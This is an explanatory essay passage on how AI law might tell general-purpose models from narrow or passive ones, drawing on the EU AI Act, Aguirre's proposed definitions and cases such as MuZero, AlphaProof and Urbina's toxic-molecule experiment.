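The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how a company sells it. A company therefore could not make a general model count as narrow by selling it only as a mathematics tutor. The Act regulates general models but does not ban them, so a mistake in classification usually leads to the wrong paperwork. Under a ban, the same mistake could outlaw a narrow model or permit a general one.

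"Significant" and "wide" can be interpreted in many ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts even AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI. Aguirre counts MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, as general. MuZero's learning method works for chess, Go, shogi and dozens of video games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A law would have to specify whether it applied to the method or to the trained networks.

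Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that its developers designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. This definition sensibly excludes a general model with filters that block every subject except mathematics, since anyone who obtained the model's weights could remove the filters. But it would also exclude LEAP, which only proves theorems, because LEAP runs on Gemini.

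AlphaProof is harder to classify because its own network is narrow, but its developers needed Gemini to prepare its practice problems. If lawmakers banned general models but exempted AlphaProof, developers could keep using it but could not build its successor in the same way.

Few capable language models would qualify for the exemption for "passive" systems. A qualifying system must have very little ability to act by itself "even under modest modification", and a programmer can turn a language model into an agent with a short program. Aguirre acknowledges this difficulty and suggests training models that have a limited ability to plan or that avoid questions about what to do.

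A law based on breadth could also miss dangerous narrow systems. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed the goal of a system that normally avoids toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The system was both narrow and passive, and the researchers made none of the molecules. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for especially risky uses, such as expert AI in virology. Bengio likewise writes that an AI need not be completely general to become a major threat, although greater intelligence across more domains increases the danger.

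Lawmakers could instead test systems for particular dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computers, and restrict any system that has them. This rule would cover Urbina's system but not a harmless tutor, whatever model the tutor ran on. But testers can only find the abilities they look for, and a general model has far more abilities to check than a program that predicts the weather.
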